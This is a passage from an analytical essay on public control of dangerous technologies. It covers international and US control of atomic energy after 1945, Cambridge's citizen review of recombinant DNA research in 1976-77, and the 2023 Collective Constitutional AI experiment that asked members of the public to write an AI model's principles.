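3. Who can remove the deciders? A legal right to remove them counts for little unless soldiers, officials or shareholders would actually carry it out.
4. How far does their power reach? They may be able to build the technology, license it or only forbid certain uses. It also matters whether they can act against people in other countries, and whether they need to watch a few companies or everybody.
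5. Can it be undone? This applies both to the decision and to the power that enforces it. A legislature can repeal a law next year, but not the publication of a model's weights.

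## Atomic energy after 1945

For four years after the Second World War, one democracy, the United States, owned every atomic bomb in the world. During that time it tried to put the technology under public control. It proposed an international authority that would own the dangerous parts of the atomic industry everywhere, but the major powers never agreed on it. Congress also moved the American bomb program from the army to a civilian commission overseen by elected representatives. By 1960, however, the president could order the use of thousands of weapons without anyone else's approval.

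### Owning the mines

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the group. The other members were Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. They finished what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan in under eight weeks, and the government sold copies to the public for 20 cents.

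Many people wanted to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to catch violators. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) studied that idea first in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* and unanimously rejected relying on it. Every bomb starts with uranium. A factory can separate out the rare kind that explodes, or a reactor can turn some of the common kind into plutonium, which also explodes. Producing electricity from atomic energy involves nearly the same steps and equipment, so an inspector would have to work out what the owners of a lawful plant intended.

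The consultants cited an estimate that one separation plant would need 300 inspectors, who would also have to keep track of individual scientists and probably students. They doubted that capable people would want the job. They also expected each country to suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

Their solution was to change what counted as a violation. If only an international body could lawfully mine uranium, anyone else's uranium mine would be proof of cheating, whatever its owner said it was for. The plan had five parts:

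1. A new UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, would survey the world's uranium and thorium (a metal that reactors can turn into bomb material with the help of uranium) and own or lease every useful deposit.
2. It would run the mines and refineries itself.
3. It would own the separation plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives.
4. It would lease out "denatured" material, which it had spoiled for use in bombs, so that countries and companies could run research reactors, make medical isotopes and generate power under license.
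5. It would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that no country had many more on its soil than its rivals did.

The plan spread the plants among countries as a precaution in case the treaty collapsed. The authority would have no army, and a few UN guards could not stop a government from seizing a plant with soldiers, but everyone would know about the seizure. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, estimated that a country might then need 12 months to make a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret. Other countries would have similar plants on their own territory and could use the time to make bombs of their own or go to war. The plan therefore offered perhaps a year's warning and an even start, much more than anyone could expect from a secret arms race.

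The plan relied on a kind of denaturing that isn't technically possible, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's study of these negotiations, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). Barnard and his co-authors knew that a determined country could remove the denaturant, and they expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move. But if leased fuel was more dangerous than they thought, the authority would have had to inspect far more, or take over more of the industry.

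The authority would have held a monopoly on building, the most dangerous of the powers that critics of central control worry about. Its power would have been limited because it had no troops to defend its property in other countries, and because the consultants wanted to leave every reasonably safe activity to nations and companies. They worried that too much centralization might "make the price of security seem too high", but they still expected the authority's own plants to produce about half of all atomic power.

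The Acheson-Lilienthal Report gave little detail about who would control its proposed international atomic authority. It suggested that some part of the UN, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee the authority roughly as congressional committees oversee American agencies. Voters would have been several steps removed from any decision, and Stalin's government would have been one of the overseers.

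### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal at the UN. Truman would not give up American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The plan Baruch presented on June 14, 1946, kept the authority but put much more weight on punishing violators. Under the UN Charter, any of five great powers can block Security Council action, so a great power that broke the treaty could have vetoed its own punishment. Baruch wanted to remove the veto in such cases. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

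Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". The clause was probably also unnecessary. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the only real punishment for a great power would have been the threat of war, which other countries could make without the Council's approval.

The order of the steps mattered more. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to a uranium survey early on, while the United States still had its bombs and could withdraw. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto and list it among Baruch's changes. But Barnard and colleagues had also wanted the authority to begin with raw materials, and had left open how long the United States would keep making bombs.

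Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a draft international convention that reversed the order. Countries would ban atomic bombs at once and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council would supervise with the veto intact. In July Gromyko said that the Council could also impose sanctions, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*.

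The American proposal put inspection first, so the Soviet Union would have revealed its mines while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet proposal put disarmament first, which meant the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was making some. Current proposals for an AI treaty have the same sequencing problem.

The Soviet position softened. In October a scientific adviser warned Moscow that it seemed to oppose any checking, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts from his papers. By December the Soviet side also accepted that inspectors could make day-to-day decisions by majority vote. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, described the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement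 left.

That was too hopeful. A cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), records that Gromyko still wanted prohibition to come first and the control system to be under the Security Council. Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

On December 30, 1946, after 82 meetings, the UN's atomic commission adopted the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council, and OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947. The UN General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6 in 1948, but the endorsement had no effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

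Large majorities of governments could not bind the one government whose consent they needed. This fits the critics' claim that a public decision fails when it doesn't bind those who disagree. Nobody ever set up an authority strong enough to bind dissenting governments, so this case provides no evidence about whether such an authority would have become a danger itself.

### A civilian commission and its secrets

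During the same months, Congress was deciding who would control atomic energy at home. The army backed a bill that would have given soldiers a large role. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against that bill, and Congress instead passed one by Senator Brien McMahon, which became the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. It created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The commission owned the country's fissionable material and the plants that produced it, and took over bomb production. Lilienthal became its first chairman.

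Congress wanted to stay "currently informed", so it also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. The committee continuously studied the Atomic Energy Commission's work and could send its own bills to both houses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, the committee had such a good reputation that the 9/11 Commission recommended it in 2004 as a model for overseeing intelligence agencies.

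But the same law made atomic information unusually secret. Information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or generating atomic power counted as "restricted data" from the moment it existed, unless the commission released it. Anyone who passed it on intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty. Members of the joint committee could therefore learn things they weren't allowed to tell their voters. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and that April the commissioners even left the number out of their written report to Truman and told him in person.

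Secrecy weakens elected control because voters can't punish mistakes they never hear about. It also left the public dependent on a committee whose members tended to like the technology. According to Stanford University's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, the committee did a great deal to encourage peaceful uses of atomic energy. In 1949 its chairman, McMahon, also lobbied hard for a far more powerful bomb.

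### The hydrogen bomb decision

An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light ones, and designers can make it almost as powerful as they like. After the Soviet test, some American scientists and officials wanted a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb.

The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, met for three days at the end of October 1949. All eight who attended opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Six said the country should never build it, because using it would mean slaughtering civilians on a vast scale. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other nations to join in renouncing it. The five commissioners then split three to two against going ahead. Senator McMahon and the military leadership argued strongly for the program.

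Truman asked three men to advise him on whether to develop the hydrogen bomb: Lilienthal, Acheson (by then secretary of state) and Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense. They met as a full group only twice. On January 31, 1950, they recommended going ahead, though Lilienthal had serious doubts. By Lilienthal's account, the meeting with Truman lasted about seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, was told that they could, and approved the work.

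About forty people took part in the decision, not counting their staffs. They were the advisers, the commissioners, the joint committee, the heads of the armed forces, the two secretaries and the president. Almost no one else in the country had a part in it. A senator had accidentally revealed the project on television in November, and newspapers had reported it, but the arguments on each side stayed secret. In 1946, by contrast, ordinary readers could buy the plan for 20 cents and judge it before their government acted on it.

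An open debate might have led to the same decision, since polling soon afterward suggested that most Americans approved. But it could have tested the weakest parts of the case. The design that scientists had in 1950 would not have worked, and they found a practical one only in 1951. The government also did not seriously try the offer that Fermi and Rabi suggested. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and Zaidi and Dafoe date the Soviet test to November 1955. The two countries' combined arsenals grew from more than 100 bombs in 1949 to more than 10,000 a decade later.

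### How the decision to launch became one person's

The 1946 Act contains nothing about using nuclear weapons, as The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out, though people often cite it as the only law behind the president's power to launch them. The Act lets the president direct how the commission makes the weapons and when it hands them to the armed forces.

The president's power to decide when to use atomic bombs grew mostly out of orders and habit. On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered the army not to drop another without his express permission. A 1948 policy paper from the National Security Council, which advises the president on defense, left the decision to the president. That year Truman also refused to transfer the bombs from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the military, saying he didn't want some dashing lieutenant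 colonel to decide when to drop one.

As the nuclear arsenal grew during the 1950s, the military took custody of most of it so that bombers and missiles could be ready at short notice. President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. Under President Kennedy, engineers began fitting weapons with electronic locks that crews could open only with a code from higher command, which reduced the danger from a rogue officer.

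A missile from Russia can reach the United States in about half an hour, and one from a submarine can arrive sooner. A president who wanted to launch before the missiles landed might have only a few minutes to decide. The launch procedure therefore sends a verified presidential order straight to the launch crews. Military advisers may object, but the procedure does not require their agreement or that of the secretary of defense or Congress. The same procedure applies if the president decides to strike first and has weeks to decide.

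### Winner, Dahl and Scarry

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that some technologies are compatible with many kinds of society, while others require a particular arrangement of power. The atomic bomb was his clearest example of the second kind. In his view, a weapon that can destroy a city needs a rigid chain of command, whichever country owns it, because letting the crew vote on its use would be unsafe. He added that a democracy may be able to keep this authoritarian structure separate from the rest of its politics, but he doubted that the separation would hold by itself.

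The record supports him on the need for a chain of command, but less on who must be at the top. Every nuclear state has such a chain, and electronic locks made the American one stricter. But the United States kept its bombs in civilian hands for several years without losing control of them, and Pakistan assigns the decision to a committee, at least on paper. Two or three officials could share the power to give the orders that a crew has to obey.

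Winner's worry that the hierarchy would spread was well founded. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was among the charges. After that, any adviser who considered disagreeing knew they might lose their clearance too.

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that Americans had in effect handed nuclear policy to guardians, the wise rulers of Plato's *Republic*, because they believed the subject was too difficult for ordinary people. Dahl answered that a nuclear strategist also has to decide how many lives to risk, and for what, and a physics degree gives nobody special skill at that. Even if it did, rulers whom nobody can remove have little reason to keep using their skill for everyone else's benefit.

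In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Robert Dahl suggested that about a thousand citizens, drawn by lot, could study a difficult question for a year and publish their conclusions. He didn't claim that the public already understood nuclear strategy.

The hydrogen bomb decision only partly supports Dahl's argument. The scientific advisers' reports mixed physics with moral and political judgments, on which the advisers had no special authority. But an elected president overruled them after hearing from other officials, so a small circle of politicians and officials, more than experts, made the decision. War plans support Dahl's argument better, since military staffs chose thousands of targets with very little civilian review.

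The writer Kenan Malik similarly thinks today's warnings about AI serve partly to protect powerful companies from scrutiny. *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology* (Malik, 2024) retells H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic war leads an educated elite to impose a world government without asking the public. After 1945, officials used the danger of atomic energy to avoid scrutiny even though the danger was real, so Malik's point does not depend on doubting the dangers of AI.

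Elaine Scarry, who teaches literature at Harvard, goes furthest, arguing in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons are incompatible with constitutional government. The American Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, so representatives have to debate it in public. The Second Amendment, as she reads it, spreads the country's military power among its people. A leader who wants an ordinary war therefore needs consent from both the legislature and a large number of citizens willing to fight, but a president can use nuclear weapons without either. She concludes that the country must dismantle them to restore its constitution.

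People now fear that AI armies would take away popular leverage, and the bomb produced an early version of that loss. Major Harold Hering's case shows how little consent remained. In 1973, while training to launch missiles, he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force later discharged him.

Parts of Scarry's history overstate how much democratic consent older wars had. Conscripts who face prison for refusing to fight have not consented in any ordinary sense. American presidents also waged war in Korea and Vietnam without a declaration of war, using weapons that needed large armies, so Congress had been losing control over war for reasons other than the bomb.

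If only the United States adopted her remedy and disarmed, Americans would regain their say over their own government but would remain exposed to Russian and Chinese weapons over which they have no say. If every country disarmed, someone would have to check that they had, which is the same problem that defeated Baruch's plan.

### Secrecy, rivalry and speed

Defenders of democratic control can reply that this power became concentrated for reasons other than public control. Rivalry with the Soviet Union made leaders want more weapons, secrecy kept the public out, and fast missiles left no time to consult anyone. The Soviet Union is good evidence for this reply, because a few men ended up controlling its weapons too, even though it had no real public control.

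The dates support most of this reply. Secrecy and rivalry explain the hydrogen bomb decision fairly well, but speed does not. Truman gave his approval three months after the advisers met, and a usable weapon was still years away. Speed doesn't explain the 1948 rule on presidential authority either, because bombers took hours to reach their targets and long-range missiles did not yet exist.

Truman reserved the decision to use atomic weapons for himself, mainly to keep it from the generals. This was public control in the sense that an elected civilian took power from unelected soldiers. So public control put the decision in one office and never required a second elected official to agree. Missiles later gave people a reason to leave the decision there.

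Congress could still decide whether to launch a nuclear first strike. Since 2016, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill to stop a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress has declared war, but Congress has not passed it. Opponents say the bill would weaken deterrence by making enemies less afraid of what the president might do, and would intrude on the president's role as commander in chief. Both objections are serious, but neither is that Congress would lack time to decide.

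The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* (2007) that governments concentrate authority at home partly because they fear armed rivals abroad. Alexander Hamilton made the same case for the American union in 1787, warning that separate states would fear one another, build standing armies and strengthen their executives. Nuclear weapons take this concentration to an extreme that Deudney calls despotic, because one person decides in minutes whether to use them and the millions who would be killed have no representation in the decision.

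Deudney wants states to restrain one another without putting a ruler over all of them. They would agree to keep fewer weapons, hold them less ready to fire and let each other verify this. If a surprise attack became harder, no president would need the power to answer one in minutes, and legislatures could take back some of their role. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan relied on a related idea. It would have spread plants among rivals so that each could respond if another cheated. But it would also have made one body the owner of everything, which mutual restraint does not require.

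Arms control has partly tested this argument. The world's stock of warheads fell from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s to around 12,000, and American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases, but the president's sole authority didn't change. However, both countries kept hundreds of missiles ready to launch within minutes, and those missiles make a fast decision seem necessary, so the argument hasn't decisively failed. Arms control also proved easy to undo. The United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals expired in February 2026.

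### The five answers

The proposed authority, the civilian commission and the president's power to launch get quite different answers to the five questions.

| | International authority (never created) | US Atomic Energy Commission | Launching the weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Its managers, under a UN body | Five civilians, with the president deciding how many weapons to make | The president |
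| Who can veto? | Under Baruch's terms, no country could veto a punishment | Congress, through laws and budgets | Nobody, although officers might refuse an order they think illegal |
| Who can remove the deciders? | Governments, by rules that nobody wrote | The president, for misconduct or neglect; Congress, by abolishing the commission | Voters every four years, or Congress by impeachment |
| How far does the power reach? | Uranium and thorium everywhere, but no army | Fissionable material and atomic secrets in the United States | Most of the world |
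| Can it be undone? | A country could seize the plants on its soil | Yes; Congress abolished the commission in 1974 | The rule could change, but a launch could not be recalled |

Democratic control worked best with the Atomic Energy Commission, which was powerful and secretive, but which Congress split up after losing confidence in it. The president's authority to launch nuclear weapons is harder to classify. It counts as elected control because voters choose the president and can remove him, but elections are too slow to check a decision made in minutes. Most of the people a launch would kill also live in other countries and cannot vote for the president.

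## Gene-splicing research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976-77

In 1976 a panel of Cambridge residents, among them a nun, an engineer and a former mayor, spent four months studying whether Harvard could safely splice genes in their city. They decided it could, with more safeguards than the federal government asked for, and the city council turned most of their advice into law. This decision gave nobody much power over anyone else, whereas the bomb had left one person able to order the death of millions.

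In recombinant DNA research, scientists join pieces of DNA from different organisms and put them into a living cell, usually a bacterium. The cell copies the new DNA as it multiplies and may make whatever substance the added genes code for.

### The scientists' own pause

Scientists were the first to raise the alarm. In 1971 one of them objected to a colleague's plan to put a virus that causes tumors in some animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The objector feared that the hybrid might escape, survive and cause a new disease. The colleague gave up the experiment, as Park and Thacher recount in *Dealing With Experts* (1977).

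In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria resistance genes that their species didn't already have. The other attached genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy.

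The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California. Most were molecular biologists. Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, also counts 16 journalists, three lawyers and a medical ethicist. The participants agreed to resume the work, with stricter precautions for experiments that looked more dangerous.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, turned this idea into guidelines. The guidelines ranked laboratories by security, from P1 (lowest) to P4 (highest), and called for weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. But they bound only researchers who took federal money, and most members of the panel that wrote them already used the technique or planned to. Jonathan King, a biochemist who opposed the work, compared this to letting the tobacco industry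 write the rules on tobacco safety.

### The hearings

Harvard wanted to turn some rooms in its biology building into a P3 laboratory. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), the university announced a public meeting in a local newspaper's classified pages, and the notice didn't mention recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists objected to the plan, including Ruth Hubbard and her husband, the Nobel laureate George Wald. In June 1976 the *Boston Phoenix* put the dispute on its cover, and one of Mayor Alfred Vellucci's secretaries noticed it. Vellucci had fought Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking.

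The council held its first hearing on June 23, the day NIH released its guidelines. MIT's film *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) shows Vellucci telling the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their jargon. He asked whether they could guarantee zero risk, which no scientist could honestly do. Mark Ptashne, who had planned the laboratory, called the danger purely hypothetical. Hubbard answered that people who worked with the bacteria would inevitably carry them outside on their skin and clothes.

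Vellucci wanted to ban all recombinant DNA work for two years. On July 7 the council instead voted 5-4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium that covered only P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. In September it voted unanimously to extend the moratorium for another three months.

### A board without geneticists

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976), Sullivan explained that he had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of experts because the city's problem had arisen from disagreement among scientists, and he doubted he could find a knowledgeable one who hadn't already taken a side.

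He chose nine residents instead. They included a public health nurse, a doctor who specialized in infectious diseases, two former city councillors and Sheldon Krimsky, who taught at Tufts University. None of them did genetic research. The city's health commissioner chaired the board at first but gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest.

Sullivan asked them only whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. They could hire consultants with his approval and ask the universities for laboratory plans, but their role was only advisory. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, then deliberated for 25 hours. The witnesses ranged from NIH officials to laboratory technicians.

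Scheffler writes that the board wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". Nobody could offer such proof for experiments that had hardly begun, so in practice the members seem to have asked which extra precautions would make the remaining risk acceptable. Their answer was unanimous, and the council received it in January 1977. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually* reported that both Wald and Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biochemist who had publicly debated against him, praised the board's work.

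### What the law required

Vellucci tried once more for a full ban and failed. On February 7, 1977, the council passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none, with Vellucci voting for it. Its main requirements were:

- Everyone in the city had to follow the NIH guidelines, whoever paid for the research.
- P3 experiments had to use bacteria that NIH had certified as weakened.
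- Laboratories had to train their staff, test their bacteria for resistance to antibiotics, and try to find out whether the bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines.
- Each institution's own safety committee had to include at least one outsider whom the city's health board approved.
- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposed experiment and visit the laboratories.

The ordinance banned P4 work altogether. A violator faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

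The *Crimson* called these rules only slightly stricter than NIH's, but David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to his provost that the city forbade experiments that NIH allowed. Harvard's biologists had no P3 laboratory yet, so some borrowed space at MIT or in New York. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who feared delays, did some of his most important gene cloning at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory. By the time Harvard finished its own laboratory, NIH had relaxed the guidelines, and nobody used the new laboratory for P3 experiments.

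### The city forgets its law, and a company asks for it back

In 1978 the council accidentally repealed the ordinance while passing another one. By the following spring the Biohazards Committee had lost so many members that it could no longer enforce anything. The repeal came to light only in 1980, when Biogen, a new biotechnology company, wrote to ask about opening a laboratory.

One of Biogen's investors suggested that it go somewhere with fewer rules. But its American scientific advisers wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT, and an executive argued that Cambridge had already had its fight over gene-splicing, while the neighboring towns were unpredictable. A rival, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville first, where 200 residents came to a meeting and officials wouldn't issue a permit. It then met hostile neighbors in Boston, and settled in Cambridge in 1982.

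In April 1981 the council passed a new ordinance by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against. It covered large-scale commercial work, which NIH's rules did not, and required annual inspections partly at the companies' expense. Biogen accepted all this but refused to reapply for its permit every year, since it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building.

Cambridge Day reports that 130 biotechnology companies held permits in Cambridge by June 2026, and that recombinant DNA has caused no known public health crisis anywhere. Scheffler argues that the rules helped the industry grow, partly because banks and landlords wanted evidence that a company had passed the city's review. There is good evidence that the strict rules didn't drive companies away, but it is harder to say that they attracted any, because Harvard and MIT were also in Cambridge and the industry grew quickly in California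 under looser rules.

The city's motives changed over time. Cambridge had been losing factory jobs for decades, and biotechnology offered new ones. When Sullivan revived the Biohazards Committee in 1980, he told it not to obstruct the industry. The head of the Genetics Institute recalled Vellucci privately promising to "roast" him at a public hearing while assuring him that the company was welcome. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of genetically engineered bacteria down a sink, but the company still got its larger plant. Congress's atomic energy committee had also come to favor the industry it oversaw. In Cambridge, though, the public had lost interest as well, since no residents came to oppose the plant at that year's hearings.

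### Should a city limit research?

Many scientists thought the city should not rule on research. The 1977 essay *Who Decides Who Decides?* describes the common view among professors that people outside a field should not constrain inquiry in it, and warns that giving up the university's right to decide would set a precedent. Sidney Udenfriend, who sat on NIH's advisory committee, feared that once laypeople questioned one kind of experiment, they would question others.

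The board answered in its report that the pursuit of knowledge "cannot serve as a justification for introducing risks to the public" unless informed citizens accept those risks. This is a good answer when research might infect the neighbors, but not when they simply dislike what the scientists are studying. Gilbert later recalled that some people thought moving genes between species broke God's law. Masley's fear of a majority forcing its beliefs on everyone else applies here, and Sullivan's narrow question protected against that because it gave the board no reason to rule on theology.

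Critics on the left thought the question was too narrow. Park and Thacher wanted the board to ask who would profit from genetic engineering, what people would use it for, and how it might affect the environment. They conceded that a committee under such public scrutiny could hardly have gone that far on its own. The board said in its report that the wider ethical questions deserved a broad public debate but lay outside its assignment. A city could not have done much with the answers anyway, because scientists elsewhere could have carried on even if Cambridge had voted against altering human genes.

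The geneticist George Church, who worked on recombinant DNA at Harvard in those years, makes the more damaging criticism that the debate dealt almost entirely with accidents and ignored the possibility that someone might engineer a dangerous organism on purpose. Bioterrorism is a public health problem, so it fell within even the narrow question being debated.

Leber doubts that the citizens mattered as much as the story suggests. Cambridge had used citizens' committees before, and much of the debate was a quarrel among scientists that had moved from Harvard to city hall. Harvard and MIT also ran a publicity campaign and got Nobel laureates to write to the mayor. But the citizens' board imposed conditions that the universities hadn't wanted, which is hard to explain if it only gave the scientists a place to argue. Leber is right that the board depended on the scientists' quarrel. Park and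 Thacher, who admired the board, also thought it could challenge Harvard's experts only because other experts were willing to contradict them in public.

### Who held the power

The elected council made the decision, with advice from the board. The universities could argue their case but had no veto. Congress could have overruled the city, but it passed none of the more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA that it considered between 1976 and 1978. Voters could replace the whole council every two years. The council could forbid experiments only within the city. It could easily reverse its own decision, and once did so by mistake, but nobody could have recalled an organism that escaped.

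The Biohazards Committee nearly ceased to exist, although critics of democratic control expect whoever enforces a public decision to become too powerful. Local health officials had considerable formal authority. In a 1980s case about toxic chemicals, the state's highest court upheld a Cambridge ban and said health authorities didn't have to give reasons for their regulations. But that authority was limited to health hazards, and checking a laboratory's bacteria required no surveillance of anyone who didn't work there.

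### Why it worked in Cambridge

The city had only a few laboratories to watch, and everyone knew where they were. The universities also depended on NIH grants, so NIH did much of the enforcement. This probably explains why the committee's collapse caused so little trouble. Biogen had no such grants, but it badly wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, which gave the city some leverage. California companies had more choice, and Genentech and Cetus both picked towns where they expected less regulation. When a town votes on a data center today, the developer may also be able to go elsewhere.

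People treated the danger as local, although it might not have been. Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, asked why anyone was talking just about Cambridge, since an escaped organism could affect the whole world. He meant to play down the risk to residents, but his remark shows a serious weakness in local control. If the organisms had been as dangerous as people feared, an accident in Cambridge could have killed people in Boston, who had no vote on the laboratory. Strict rules in Cambridge would also have done little to protect its residents if researchers had responded by moving the work to Somerville.

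The moratorium lasted about six months and did little harm. Some scientists may have missed a discovery because of it, but nobody expected the delay to make the country lose a war. Truman's advisers could not assume the same when they considered delaying the hydrogen bomb.

The danger also proved much smaller than people had feared, so the board's decision to let the research go ahead looks wise now. Its members deserve credit for staying calm when Mayor Vellucci was talking about Frankenstein. But the city never had to turn away something both profitable and deadly, and by 1982 the prospect of tax revenue had won over even Vellucci.

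## Asking the public to write an AI model's rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to write rules for an AI model, then trained a model on the result. The participants were advising the company that was building the product, which could ignore them, whereas the residents on Cambridge's review board had advised a council that could close a laboratory. A few months later Taiwan's government consulted 447 citizens about AI on large online platforms. A law that binds companies followed, although the consultation had less to do with the law than its main advocate suggests.

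### Writing the constitution

Anthropic shapes its models' behavior with a method called Constitutional AI. The company writes a list of principles, the constitution. During training, the model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a second AI model picks the one that better fits a principle. Many of these choices together teach the first model which kinds of answer to give, so whoever writes the principles has real influence over what the model tells people. In 2023, Anthropic's own employees wrote them, borrowing from documents such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

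For the experiment, a survey firm recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) explains that the firm could not match them by race. The organizers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because unscreened participants in the pilots had submitted off-topic remarks. The screening made the results more usable but excluded people who pay no attention to AI, even though it will affect them too.

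Each participant used the online tool Polis to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could then add statements for others to vote on. The organizers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them from Anthropic's own principles. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything it judged irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275 statements. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's post about the experiment, gives examples of the discarded statements. One was a proposal to keep AI from people with criminal records. It concerned who may use AI, but the organizers were collecting rules about how a chatbot should answer.

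### How the votes counted

Software sorted the participants into groups by how they voted, and found two. Before the organizers removed invalid entries, group A had 708 people and group B had 386. Each statement then received a score:

score = (share of A that agrees) × (share of B that agrees)

Suppose 95% of group A and 50% of group B agree with a statement. About 79% of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support.

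The organizers, not the participants, decided how many statements to include. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, because Anthropic's constitution contained 95 and they wanted the two documents to be comparable. They merged similar statements and rewrote each as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

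A statement with 79% support could fail, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) isn't quite right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. But the scoring protects a minority only if that minority is large enough, and votes differently enough, to form its own group. Software that found only two groups might have grouped the Muslims in Masley's town with people who opposed their mosque.

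Requiring broad agreement also kept the hardest questions out of the rules. Some participants wanted AI to put the common good ahead of individual rights, while others wanted it to put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, and neither statement passed. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, they left the model to settle conflicts between principles, although people most need a rule for these conflicts.

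About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. More of its rules described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

### How the two models compared

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They performed about equally well:

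| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The ratings work like chess ratings and come from paid testers who talked to two models at once and chose the better answer. A lead of 22 points means testers preferred the company's model in about 53% of comparisons, a difference that Huang and colleagues call only just statistically significant.

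The public's model scored lower for bias in all nine categories tested, including disability and physical appearance, though Anthropic calls the difference small. The test uses questions that can't be answered from the information given, and measures whether the model falls back on a stereotype.

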